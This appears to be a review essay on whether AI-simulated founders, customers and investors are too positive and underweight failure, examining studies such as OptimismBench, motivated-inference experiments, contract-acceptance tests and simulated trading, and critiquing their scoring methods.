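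When asked who deserved credit for Bangladesh's declaration of independence in 1971, a real supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party accused the rival Awami League of deliberately distorting history and said that the League's leader had failed to make a clear declaration. GPT-5, playing a Nationalist Party supporter, called that leader an important figure and described the war as "a collective effort of millions". Its answer politely took the Nationalist Party's side but left out the accusation and the leader's alleged failure.

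Part of the gap reflects the topic of the questions rather than a more positive outlook. "Liberation" was among the happy words that raised the models' score, and several questions were about the Liberation War, so a model could score higher just by naming the war. The real people's average was also above the scale's midpoint of 5, and earlier research by Dodds and others had found that human language in general leans positive. A positive score is therefore normal, and only the 0.39 gap suggests something particular to the models.

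The failures in these answers are those of governments and political leaders, and someone who avoids mentioning a failed coup might still speak frankly about a failed company. Prama and colleagues also acknowledge that the questionnaire was fairly small. But the study shows that simulated people can leave failure out of a subject full of it, even when real people mention it in answer to the same questions.

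Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, made perhaps the fairest comparison with people. They asked 126 Americans to describe themselves, their average day, their aspirations, their values, their defining traits and their skills. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answered the same six questions as people with similar demographic details. Both sets of answers were self-descriptions, so they offered the same opportunity to make a good impression.

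The models still sounded more positive than the people for every racial group, both with VADER, which adds up scores for listed words, and with RoBERTa, a neural network that processes whole passages. For Hispanic personas, where the gap was among the largest, the average RoBERTa score was 0.81 for the models and 0.48 for the people, on a scale from −1 to +1.

A comparison of vocabulary showed a smaller sign of the same thing. The word "try" was among the 15 most characteristic words in real people's answers for five of the six racial groups, but for none of the groups in the models' answers. People who say they try to do something often imply that they don't always succeed.

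Hardship appeared in the models' texts, unlike in the study by Li and colleagues, but mainly as something that had made the person stronger. "Resilience" was one of the most characteristic words in the simulated Black Americans' answers. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues focused on ethnic minorities, whom models often describe in terms of struggle. If a model treats business failure the same way, Marta's biography would present her bankruptcy as the experience that taught her how to succeed. The bankruptcy would raise her expectations when it should perhaps lower them. A researcher who only checked whether the word "bankruptcy" appeared would miss this effect.

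### From cheerful wording to inflated forecasts

None of these four studies compared tone with the odds that the same simulated people gave a business. The 10% forecast with the great team shows that a positive tone can accompany low odds. A founder may praise the team because the odds are poor and the team needs encouragement, and a pessimistic investor may compliment a company while turning it down.

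Cheerful wording could still affect forecasts, because the model generates its answers from the persona's text. To test this, a researcher could write two biographies of Marta with identical facts, one warm and one flat in tone, and ask the model for her odds with each. If tone didn't change the odds but leaving out a bankruptcy did, sentiment scores would not measure what affects the forecasts.

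*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from simulated customers. In the study, 451 people worked through 165 tasks with AI agents and rated the agents on eight aspects of quality. Users simulated by 31 models were more cooperative than the people and gave uniformly more positive ratings. More capable models weren't necessarily closer to the people. The warmth can therefore affect scores that a company might act on, as well as wording, although rating a service is easier than predicting whether a business will survive.

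*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined this warmth in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a model everything said so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

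Among customers who never paid in reality, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, against 13.5% of the simulated ones. Messages that weighed up the offer, for example by asking about the price, made up 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. The simulated customers made practically no extra decisions to buy. In this test, a founder who counted interested customers would have overestimated demand, while one who counted decisions to buy would not. But each simulated message followed a real conversation, which kept the simulation close to what the customer had actually said. A simulation running on its own might differ more from real customers.

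Chen concludes that the error comes almost entirely from the simulations of customers who didn't buy. On average, their simulated messages were 0.40 steps too close to a purchase, compared with 0.09 steps for buyers. Even a perfect simulator would show some difference of this kind, because a customer's real message can reflect things that aren't in the conversation so far, such as a decision made at home that morning. Without that information, a simulator will tend to be too warm for customers who are about to leave and too cold for those who are about to buy. The simulated messages were, if anything, slightly too warm for buyers as well, which is better evidence of excess warmth.

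Chen tried to reduce the error by telling the model that the customer might be uninterested or impatient. This cut the average error to about a fifth but hardly changed the difference between the two groups, which Chen takes as a sign that better prompts can't solve the problem. However, part of that difference would remain even with a perfect simulator, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen suggests.

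A simulated person can also sound agreeable while still disputing facts. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared simulated replies with what real users wrote next to a chatbot. The main GPT model tested reacted much less than real users did to whether the chatbot challenged or endorsed their opinion, while another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users. The main GPT model reacted more to whether the chatbot seemed factually wrong, and it even corrected the opinion that its simulated user was supposed to hold. A simulated Marta built on such a model might praise her company in every sentence and still correct anyone who gave it a 90% chance, even if her description said that she believed that estimate.

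## Experiments on probability judgments

A simulated customer can consistently praise a product and still give it a low chance of success, so researchers have to ask for a number to learn what a model expects. A single estimate can't show whether the model is optimistic without actual outcomes to compare it with, so researchers often ask two related questions and compare the answers.

### Sixty scenarios with two questions each

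Cho and Koshiyama took this approach in OptimismBench, published in July 2026. They wrote 60 short scenarios, ten in each of six areas, including business, health habits and studying. In one, the owner of a neighbourhood clothing shop is thinking of selling online. She or he has basic computer skills but has never run an online shop, and a few regular customers have asked to order that way. The model estimates the chance, from 0 to 100, that the online channel becomes profitable and, in a separate query, the chance that it doesn't.

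OptimismBench's scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to check the answers against. The instructions tell the model that it is "an outside observer" and not a participant. The benchmark therefore tests how models judge other people's plans, and a model playing the shop's owner might answer differently.

Each of the 16 models answered every question at least five times. Fourteen models had positive average scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, and Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic. They call Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) pessimistic. On business questions, GPT-5.4-mini averaged +15.2, GPT-5.4 +7.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 −6.5, all fairly close to their overall scores. Asking in Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic or Russian made much less difference than switching models.

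### What the score measures

If *S* is the success estimate and *F* the failure estimate, the score is *S* − (100 − *F*), which simplifies to *S* + *F* − 100. The score depends only on the sum of the two estimates, so swapping them doesn't change it.

| Success estimate | Failure estimate | Score | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | +80 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | −80 |
| 70 | 45 | +15 | +25 |
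| 45 | 70 | +15 | −25 |
| 70 | 15 | −15 | +55 |
| 15 | 70 | −15 | −55 |

The score is positive when the model's stated chances of success and failure add up to more than 100%, and negative when they add up to less. It does not show which outcome the model favours. A model that gave every startup a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score 0, and so would a model that gave the reverse.

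An example in the paper's appendix confirms that the scoring works this way. GPT-5.4 gives a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing, so the score is 72 + 20 − 100 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as a pessimistic response, although the probability given for passing is more than three times the probability given for not passing.

Subtracting the failure estimate from the success estimate shows which outcome a model favours. Cho and Koshiyama give the average estimates for six models, as distances from 50, so readers can calculate which outcome each of those models favours.

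| Model | Average success estimate | Average failure estimate | Published score | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |

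GPT-5.4-mini has the highest score of the six but barely favours success. The gap is 1.5 points, or 0.3 using the slightly different averages given elsewhere in the paper. Cho and Koshiyama attribute its score to inflation of both chances rather than optimism, but they still count it among the 14 optimistic models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leans towards failure, consistent with its label, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, both labelled "optimistic", lean further towards failure.

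The last column can't prove pessimism either, because most plans like these may really fail. It can only rank the models, since they all answered the same questions. Averaging each model's success estimate with the one implied by its failure estimate gives about 51% for Gemini Flash 3, at the top of the table, and 46% for Gemini Pro 3.1, at the bottom. The two are much closer together than their published scores of +13 and −8 make them look. The paper doesn't give these averages for the other ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, so readers can't tell from those models' labels which outcome they favour.

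Acquiescence might explain why some models inflate both chances. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) quotes a definition from survey research: "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". Survey designers often reverse some questions, flip the answers to those, and average them with the rest, which cancels out any habit of agreeing. The OptimismBench score also flips the failure answer, but then subtracts it, so the habit counts twice. If a coherent model started adding 10 points to every chance it was asked about, it would score +20. Cho and Koshiyama write that their design separates optimism from acquiescence, but the formula mixes the two.

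Not all models share this habit. Braun found that models tended to answer "no" in English, whereas people tend to answer "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". These differences could give some models positive scores and others negative scores even if the models were equally optimistic. This is only a possibility, because a model that tends to say "yes" might not give high percentages.

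### Before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama also scored eleven open-weight models before and after post-training. Everything else about each model stayed the same, so the comparison should show the effect of post-training.

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
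| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

Post-training lowered the score of every Qwen model and raised that of every Llama model. The pattern is consistent enough to take seriously, although the two families include only nine models. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's developers rewarded helpfulness and Qwen's rewarded truthfulness.

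The researchers conclude that post-training determines whether the bias is positive or negative. The table doesn't support this for Qwen, whose finished models include two with positive scores, two with clearly negative scores and one with a score of almost exactly zero. Some of the data are also limited, because before post-training Mistral-Small-24B gave a usable answer only 11% of the time, and the two larger Llama models about 60%.

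The bigger problem is again that the scores only measure sums. Gemma-2-2b's chances of success and failure added up to about 83 on average before post-training and 136 after it. This large change in coherence could have happened without any change in which outcome the model favoured. Qwen3-14B became almost perfectly coherent, while Qwen3-4B went from coherent to incoherent. These results don't show whether training a model to please people also makes it more hopeful about their plans. Testing that would require comparing success minus failure before and after post-training, and the paper doesn't give the averages needed.

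### Recommendations, opportunities and risks

In a smaller test with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama did not ask about chances. They asked how strongly the model would recommend an action, from 0 to 100, and separately how strongly it would recommend the alternative, such as a council approving a plan for bike lanes or postponing it for further study. Six of the seven models had negative scores, from −13 to −70, and Mistral Large scored +5.5. When asked how significant a scenario's opportunities and risks were, all seven models had positive scores, from +16 to +42.

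Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as caution when models give advice and optimism when they assess a situation. If so, a model could describe an opportunity to a founder in glowing terms but not recommend pursuing it. However, they used the same formula for these ratings, and here the two answers needn't add up to 100, since a bold venture can have both large opportunities and large risks. A model that rated the opportunities 65 and the risks 75 would score +40, which counts as optimism, even though it rated the risks higher. One that rated approval 40 and further study 30 would score −30, which counts as caution, even though it favored approval.

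So the opposite signs may only mean that the models rate both sides as important and tend not to recommend either. The separate ratings would show whether this is the case, but the paper reports only the combined scores. Its appendix also gives a different prompt for the test of opportunities and risks, with instructions to name three factors and label each positive or negative, so it isn't entirely clear which question the models answered.

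### Good news, bad news and warnings

Some of the paper's other experiments bear more directly on whether models give bad news enough weight. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of good or bad background to a scenario and asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate the probability again. Good background raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, while bad background lowered them by only 7 to 10.

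The good sentences seem stronger than the bad ones, so this result may not show the underweighting of negative history that critics of simulated founders worry about. In a scenario about a startup's finances, the good news is that the company has kept several customers for multiple contract cycles. The bad news is that its expenses "have been increasing almost as quickly as its revenue", which means that revenue is growing slightly faster. That might not worry a reasonable investor. A bankruptcy or a lost customer would match the good news better. Experiments in which a model makes repeated choices and sees wins and losses of equal size avoid this problem.

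A related test gave models evidence that grew stronger in four steps, so their estimates should have kept moving in one direction. For the five models tested in English, the estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. Some of this could be random variation between answers. Still, a model told about a second and then a third failed competitor in Marta's market might not lower its estimate of her odds each time, and could even raise it. The paper doesn't separate favorable from unfavorable evidence here, so the reversals don't show optimism.

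Cho and Koshiyama also changed who was in the scenario, replacing "A person is in this situation" with "You are in this situation" or "A close friend is in this situation and asks for your advice". The effect was under 2 points, and they conclude that the models weren't being sycophantic. The test can't establish that, because no version said that the plan was the user's own, which is when sycophancy would be most likely. The result is also weak evidence about personas. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 2 points refer to the score. If they do, a model could have given much more optimistic estimates in the "you" version without any effect on the score, because raising the success estimate by 10 points and lowering the failure estimate by 10 leaves their sum unchanged.

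The last intervention was a warning to GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and that it should correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. Cho and Koshiyama compare this drop of about 3.5 points with the model's score of +10 and say that the warning removed about a third of the bias. However, the estimate and the score are different quantities. If the success and failure estimates both fell by 3.5 points, the score fell by 7. If the success estimate fell and the failure estimate rose by the same amount, in line with the warning, the score didn't change. The starting value of 49.5 is also puzzling, because GPT-5.4 averaged 54.2 for success and 55.5 for failure. The experiment shows that a warning can lower one model's estimates, but not that the lower estimates were more accurate, since the scenarios have no correct answers.

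### Using a base rate

Every model in OptimismBench correctly repeated base rates stated in a question. Cho and Koshiyama conclude from this that the bias appears only when a model has to come up with a probability itself. But repeating a stated number tests reading more than judgment, and it is easier than combining a base rate with other evidence.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested a simple version of this in October and November 2026 on models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one set of questions, a test detects 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of the others. If 1% of cases are real, false alarms far outnumber correct detections, so a positive result means only an 8.3% chance of a real case. If 30% are real, the same result means a 79.4% chance. People often neglect the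 base rate, which would lead to similar answers in both cases, but these models adjusted for it almost perfectly.

Jhang then wrote similar problems in prose and gave them to other models. Four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning missed the correct figure by 11 to 26 points on average, across several answer scales. gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned first, was within half a point.

Current models can therefore combine a base rate with other evidence if they are told how strong that evidence is. A pitch doesn't include that information, so to use the base rate properly, a model would have to estimate how much more often successful founders have, for example, two paying customers after eight months than unsuccessful ones do. If that estimate is too high, the model could overrate the company even with correct arithmetic. Jhang didn't test optimism, and no optimism test on models this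 recent seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The newest models in OptimismBench, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are about a generation older.

### Wishful thinking in character

People often think an outcome is more likely because they want it. In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) tested whether models do the same. Their design avoids the problems of OptimismBench. They told the model how likely an outcome was and varied only how much was at stake. For example, they might tell a model that simulations give a football team a 50% chance of winning, then ask it to estimate that chance as someone who badly wants the team to win or badly wants it to lose. Since the evidence is the same, any gap between the two estimates must come from what that person wants.

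The experiment was run in spring 2025 with GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3. The scenarios involved drawing balls from an urn, a hurricane, American football and quidditch, the sport from the Harry Potter books. The prompt gave the model no role, told it to imagine being in the situation, or assigned it a named character such as "Taylor, a 45-year-old professional living in Florida".

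The models usually repeated the probability they had been given. Only when playing a character did any show clear wishful thinking in both directions, with higher estimates for outcomes the character wanted and lower ones for those it dreaded. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this for football and DeepSeek V3 for quidditch. In a few other combinations, including Gemini and DeepSeek V3 on football, estimates rose for the wanted outcomes but did not fall for the dreaded ones.

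In a second experiment, Yongsatianchot and Marsella tried harder to provoke the bias. They used only the urn, where models had been most objective, and added newer and larger models. Some prompts told the model to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide it. Others added, "You feel really hopeful about the outcome." With these prompts, three models gave higher estimates for outcomes they were supposed to want.

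| Model and scenario | Stated chance | Estimate if the character wants it | Estimate if the character dreads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, football | 50% | 66.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3, quidditch | 50% | 62.5% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 3, urn, told to be emotional | 50% | 65.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, urn, told to be emotional | 50% | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, urn, told to be emotional | 50% | 52.5% | 45.0% |

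Three models, including GPT-4.5, also gave higher estimates when told to feel hopeful in cases where the character had nothing to gain or lose. Some of their answers mentioned feeling optimistic. The models seem to have acted out the word "hopeful" even though the character had no reason to hope for a particular outcome.

These results fit poorly with the idea that models are inherently optimistic. Yongsatianchot and Marsella cite earlier experiments in which people showed wishful thinking even in abstract games of chance. If people do this, the models were less prone to wishful thinking than the people they were meant to imitate, at least when the question stated the odds. The wording of a simulated founder's persona may matter a great deal. Calling a founder such as Marta "hopeful" or "passionate" could raise her estimate of her chances, while mentioning that her savings are at stake might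 do nothing. However, none of the scenarios was about business, and each condition ran only ten times. A founder's prospects are also much vaguer than a stated 50%, which leaves more room for wishes to influence the estimate.

A persona can also change how confident a model is. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B overrated their performance on test questions when they answered as experts and underrated it when they answered as laypeople, though their accuracy hardly changed. A model playing a veteran investor may therefore express more confidence than one playing a novice without judging companies any better.

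### An earlier test of optimism

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) had already tested models for optimism, as one of 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They ran 1,000 tests per bias on 20 models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the tests put the model in the position of a manager. For optimism, they asked the model how likely a good or bad situation was for an unspecified person, and then for itself. They counted the model as optimistic if it rated good situations as more likely for itself, or bad ones as less likely.

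The score is the gap between the two estimates divided by the larger one. GPT-4o averaged 0.14, equivalent to giving itself a 70% chance of something good and someone else 60%. Optimism was the 24th strongest of the 30 biases by average score. By the same formula, the business owners in the 1985 survey, who gave their own business 8.1 chances in 10 and similar businesses 5.9, would score about 0.27. The comparison is loose because the owners had real businesses, while the model had no life in which things could go well or badly. But it gives no sign that GPT-4o was more optimistic about itself than real founders are about their firms.

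A different test in the survey bears more directly on missing failures. Malberg and colleagues described a trait that 90% to 95% of good candidates had, for example in a choice between investments, and asked how useful it was for telling good candidates from bad ones. Half of the questions added that nearly the same share of bad candidates had the trait, which makes it practically worthless. The other half didn't mention bad candidates. The models rated the trait higher when the question mentioned only good candidates, with an average bias score of 0.41 on a scale from −1 to +1. This was one of the strongest biases in the survey, and GPT-4o scored 0.79.

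Denrell described this mistake in people who study only surviving companies. It is partly excusable, since a trait shared by 93% of successes could well be rarer among failures. A low score isn't necessarily better. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about zero, possibly because it ignored the figures for the bad candidates even when it had them. The strong models seem to have changed their answers when given data on the failures. This suggests that adding failures to a prompt can help, although it doesn't show that the models would ask for them.

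Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, reused nine of the survey's tests on eight models from 2024, adding a message from a biased user before the question. The nine didn't include the optimism test, but they did include one for the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. The planning fallacy was the only bias that grew stronger in all eight models, and it did so whatever bias the user's message showed. Weerasekara and colleagues interpret this as growing optimism about plans. However, they measured the size of each bias without its sign, so a model that became more pessimistic about deadlines could also have been scored as more biased.

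### Expectations about their own tasks

When a model forecasts its own work, researchers can check it for optimism within minutes by comparing the forecast with the result. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, do tasks such as solving puzzles, fixing software and managing a simulated warehouse. Partway through, the models estimated how much more of their budget they would need, measured in generated text or, for the warehouse, in money, time and storage space. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated more often than they overestimated. On tasks that ended in failure, models that had used 60% of the budget still judged success possible more than 70% of the time.

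*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found the opposite error. Models from four families overestimated how long tasks would take them by a factor of four to seven, predicting minutes for work that took seconds, probably because they had learned how long such tasks take people. The same model could therefore look optimistic about its budget and pessimistic about its schedule, so neither result shows that it is optimistic or pessimistic in general. Marta could likewise be too optimistic about sales and too cautious about programming time.

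The experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) comes closest to the situation of a founder with a mixed record. Models decided whether to accept each of a series of contracts for tasks they might fail, and could see how their earlier attempts had gone. Half of those attempts had failed, yet all the models still put their chance of success above 50%. Many of the larger models began turning down far more contracts, even though their stated odds had dropped only slightly.

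## Simulated decisions after failures and in assigned roles

A model may state high odds and still not act on them, so researchers have also studied the choices models make. Some experiments show the model the results of its earlier choices, and others assign it the role of an investor, an industrialist or a customer.

### Learning more from wins than from losses

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, play slot machines in four imaginary casinos. Each casino had two machines, each paying out either 25% or 75% of the time. Claude made 96 visits per game, and the prompt listed the payouts from its earlier choices.

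The researchers then looked for a simple learning rule that would reproduce Claude's choices. The rule keeps an estimate *V* of what a machine pays, and updates it after each result *r*:

new *V* = *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

The difference *r* − *V* is the surprise, and the learning rate *a* sets how much of the surprise goes into the new estimate. Schubert and colleagues fitted separate rates for good and bad surprises. The best-fitting rates over 50 games were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. A win therefore almost replaced the earlier estimate for a machine, while a loss barely changed it.

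To see what this does to a forecast, suppose an investor follows a type of venture that succeeds 10% of the time. The investor counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and has a learning rate of 0.3 for successes and 0.1 for failures. From an estimate of 20%, a success adds 0.3 × 0.8 and raises the estimate to 44%. A failure subtracts 0.1 × 0.2 and lowers it to 18%. Over many ventures, the estimate averages out at the level where the expected rise equals the expected fall:

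0.1 × 0.3 × (1 − *V*) = 0.9 × 0.1 × *V*

The solution is *V* = 0.25, so this investor believes that such ventures succeed two and a half times as often as they do, despite having seen every failure. The same calculation with other learning rates gives the following averages.

| Learning rates (good, bad) | Average estimate if 10% succeed | Average estimate if 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 10% | 50% |
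| 0.3 and 0.1 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.35 and 0.08 (Claude v1.3, own choices in a later game) | 33% | 81% |
| 0.87 and 0.10 (Claude v1.3, first game) | 49% | 90% |

However, Claude favoured good news only about machines it had chosen itself. In a second game, the prompt also stated what the other machine would have paid. Claude still learned more from good surprises about the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad surprises about the other. In a third game, half of the results came from visits on which "someone else played". A single learning rate for good and bad surprises was enough to describe how Claude used those results.

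Claude gave the most weight to results suggesting that it had chosen well, which is closer to confirmation bias than to optimism. If simulated founders learn this way, Marta, the founder with the bakery software, would give too little weight to her own bankruptcy but full weight to the failures of two rival firms. A simulated investor would learn most from successes in its portfolio and failures among companies it had turned down.

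The evidence for this is limited because it comes from one old model playing slot machines. The learning rates are also inferred from Claude's choices, since nobody asked it to estimate what a machine would pay. A model that tends to repeat its last choice would look much like one that ignores losses. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could have produced the pattern.

They also argue that the asymmetry can be useful, because small networks they trained only to win as much as possible in such games developed the same pattern. A gambler can pick the better machine even while overestimating both, but an investor deciding what to pay for a share of Marta's company needs an accurate estimate of its value. People in the original human experiments also showed the asymmetry, though less strongly in the first game, so a faithful simulation of a person should include some of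 it.

### High odds, cautious decisions

The contract experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, published in December 2025, recorded a model's estimated odds of success and its decisions. The model received nine offers in a row to write a short program. If it accepted, it earned a dollar if the program worked and lost a dollar if it didn't. It saw results only for the offers it accepted.

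The researchers drew the programs from 271 tasks that every model could do and 193 that none could. They ran 512 sequences, one for each possible order of feasible and infeasible tasks, so any given offer had exactly a 50% chance of being feasible. A model that accepted everything would make nothing on average.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its stated odds fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed either its odds or its decisions, and its profits stayed around zero. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than by the first, mainly because they accepted fewer offers. They became only slightly better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones.

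Declining a contract with a stated chance above 50% looks inconsistent. At 70%, for example, the expected profit from risking a dollar to win a dollar is 0.70 − 0.30, or 40 cents. The researchers' explanation is risk aversion. A risk-averse model might accept only if the stated chance is at least, say, 80%. To check this, they looked for a cut-off in the stated odds that separated each model's acceptances from its refusals, and let it vary with the money the model had already made. The cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions, so the models did act on the odds they stated, but those odds were too high.

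The high odds and the caution partly cancelled out. A simulated founder built on such a model could give an inflated forecast and then turn down a bad deal. A researcher who recorded only one of the two would judge this founder either too optimistic, from its forecast, or prudent, from its decision.

Some of the caution may have come from the prompt, though. It told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, and said that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence and that they "should be more judicious in the future". This comes close to telling them to accept fewer contracts after a failure. The small drop in their stated odds is more surprising because the prompt had told them how to interpret their failures. Running the experiment without these sentences would show how cautious the models are without being told to be.

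In another experiment, ten models repaired software in up to 70 steps and estimated their chance of success after each step. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, partly because their confidence gradually rose even on tasks they eventually failed. Founders who treat months of effort as a sign of progress make a similar mistake.

The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now about a year old. The contract experiment ran without step-by-step reasoning, because a model that reasoned first might solve the task before stating its odds of success. The models also judged their own programming, without a persona, and a model may have less information about its own limits than about what happens to bakery suppliers.

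### When bad news counts for more

A study of medical judgements found the opposite asymmetry. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, had models use the hospital records of 2,000 intensive-care patients to estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. At 4,545 points in these records, the researchers kept the earlier assessment fixed and added invented evidence that the patient's breathing had worsened or improved. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

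| Strength of the new evidence | Worse breathing raised the risk estimate by | Better breathing lowered it by | Extra share of available room used by bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | −3 points |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | +6 points |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | +16 points |

The last column corrects for how far an estimate can move in each direction. An estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30, so a rise of 45 points would use 64% of the available room, while a fall of 26 points would use 87%. With this correction, slight good news had a little more effect than slight bad news, but moderate and strong bad news still had more effect than good news of the same strength. For strong news, this held whether the earlier estimate had been low or high.

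The subject may explain the difference from the slot machines. Medical writing teaches that overlooking a patient who is getting worse is more dangerous than a false alarm, while writing about startups often praises founders for carrying on after setbacks. A model could learn these attitudes to bad news from each field's texts. The models' roles also differed, since Claude had chosen the slot machines and Qwen hadn't chosen anything. Claude's asymmetry disappeared too when someone else did the choosing.

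Models may also raise a percentage more readily than they lower it, without being optimistic or pessimistic. Zeng and Zhang asked for the chance of something bad, and bad news moved the answer more. Cho and Koshiyama added background to scenarios about people's plans, and good news moved the estimates more. In both studies, the evidence that raised the number had the larger effect. Asking for the chance that a patient will *not* need a ventilator, or that a startup will fail, would separate this tendency from a real preference for good or bad news. If the tendency is real, whether Marta looked hopeful or gloomy would depend on how the question was worded.

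Zeng and Zhang also measured how much earlier estimates influenced new ones by giving the model the same patient with different made-up estimates from an earlier assessment. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 points. When they gave the model an estimate it had actually made before, its next one became less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. In seven other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, accuracy also fell more often than it rose.

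This matters for interviews with simulated founders, where each answer becomes part of the next prompt. Suppose a researcher asks Marta for her odds, hears 80%, and only then mentions that two similar companies have failed. If she anchors on the 80%, her second answer will be higher than if the researcher had mentioned the failures first. She would seem indifferent to the failures, but part of that apparent indifference would come from the order of the questions.

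### Investors who don't follow the crowd

Giving a model a role can change its decisions in ways the role's description doesn't suggest. *Too Smart to be Human* (Garcia, 2026) simulated small investors to test whether they would buy a stock because everyone was talking about it, as real small investors tend to. An online appendix with a matching design, *GLEES Implementation Details*, describes 96 simulated investors with six personas. One persona follows the crowd on the trading app Robinhood and fears missing out ("FOMO"). Another treats trading like buying lottery tickets, and a "dividend seeker" buys only stable, well-known companies.

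The simulated investors traded Apple, Nvidia, AMC and GameStop for 252 days, about one trading year. GPT-4o mini selected the stocks to research, and GPT-4.1 mini made the trading decisions. AMC and GameStop went viral on day 60 for a third of the investors and on day 120 for another third. Mentions of the two stocks jumped from a few hundred to at least 45,000, and recent buyers from about 400 to at least 90,000. The remaining investors, the comparison group, never saw the stocks go viral.

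Going viral reduced buying by 45%. Five of the six personas bought less, and the fear-of-missing-out (FOMO) persona, which Garcia had expected to react strongly, hardly changed. Garcia's explanation is that training text contains more advice on how people should invest than descriptions of how they do. Advice columns recommend ignoring hype, so the model ignores it even when playing a persona meant to be swayed by it.

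The simulated investors also sold their losing stocks promptly, whereas real investors tend to hold losers too long and sell winners too early. If this difference carried over to venture funding, a simulated investor would give up on a struggling company sooner than a real one, which is the opposite of giving failure too little weight.

Parts of the design may have exaggerated the drop in buying. One persona was instructed to avoid viral stocks, and the dividend seeker was instructed specifically to avoid AMC and GameStop. The dividend seeker's buying fell the most, by almost 10 percentage points, which is odd because its instructions should already have kept it from buying either stock. Trading costs also seem to have risen at the same time, since 61% of the FOMO persona's explanations for doing nothing mentioned them. No people played the same game, so the comparison is with published research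 on real markets.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) allows a closer comparison with people because it adapted a trading game from human laboratory experiments. Traders buy and sell an asset whose true value they can calculate. When people play, prices often climb far above that value before they crash. The models kept prices near the true value, formed only weak bubbles and varied less in their strategies than people do.

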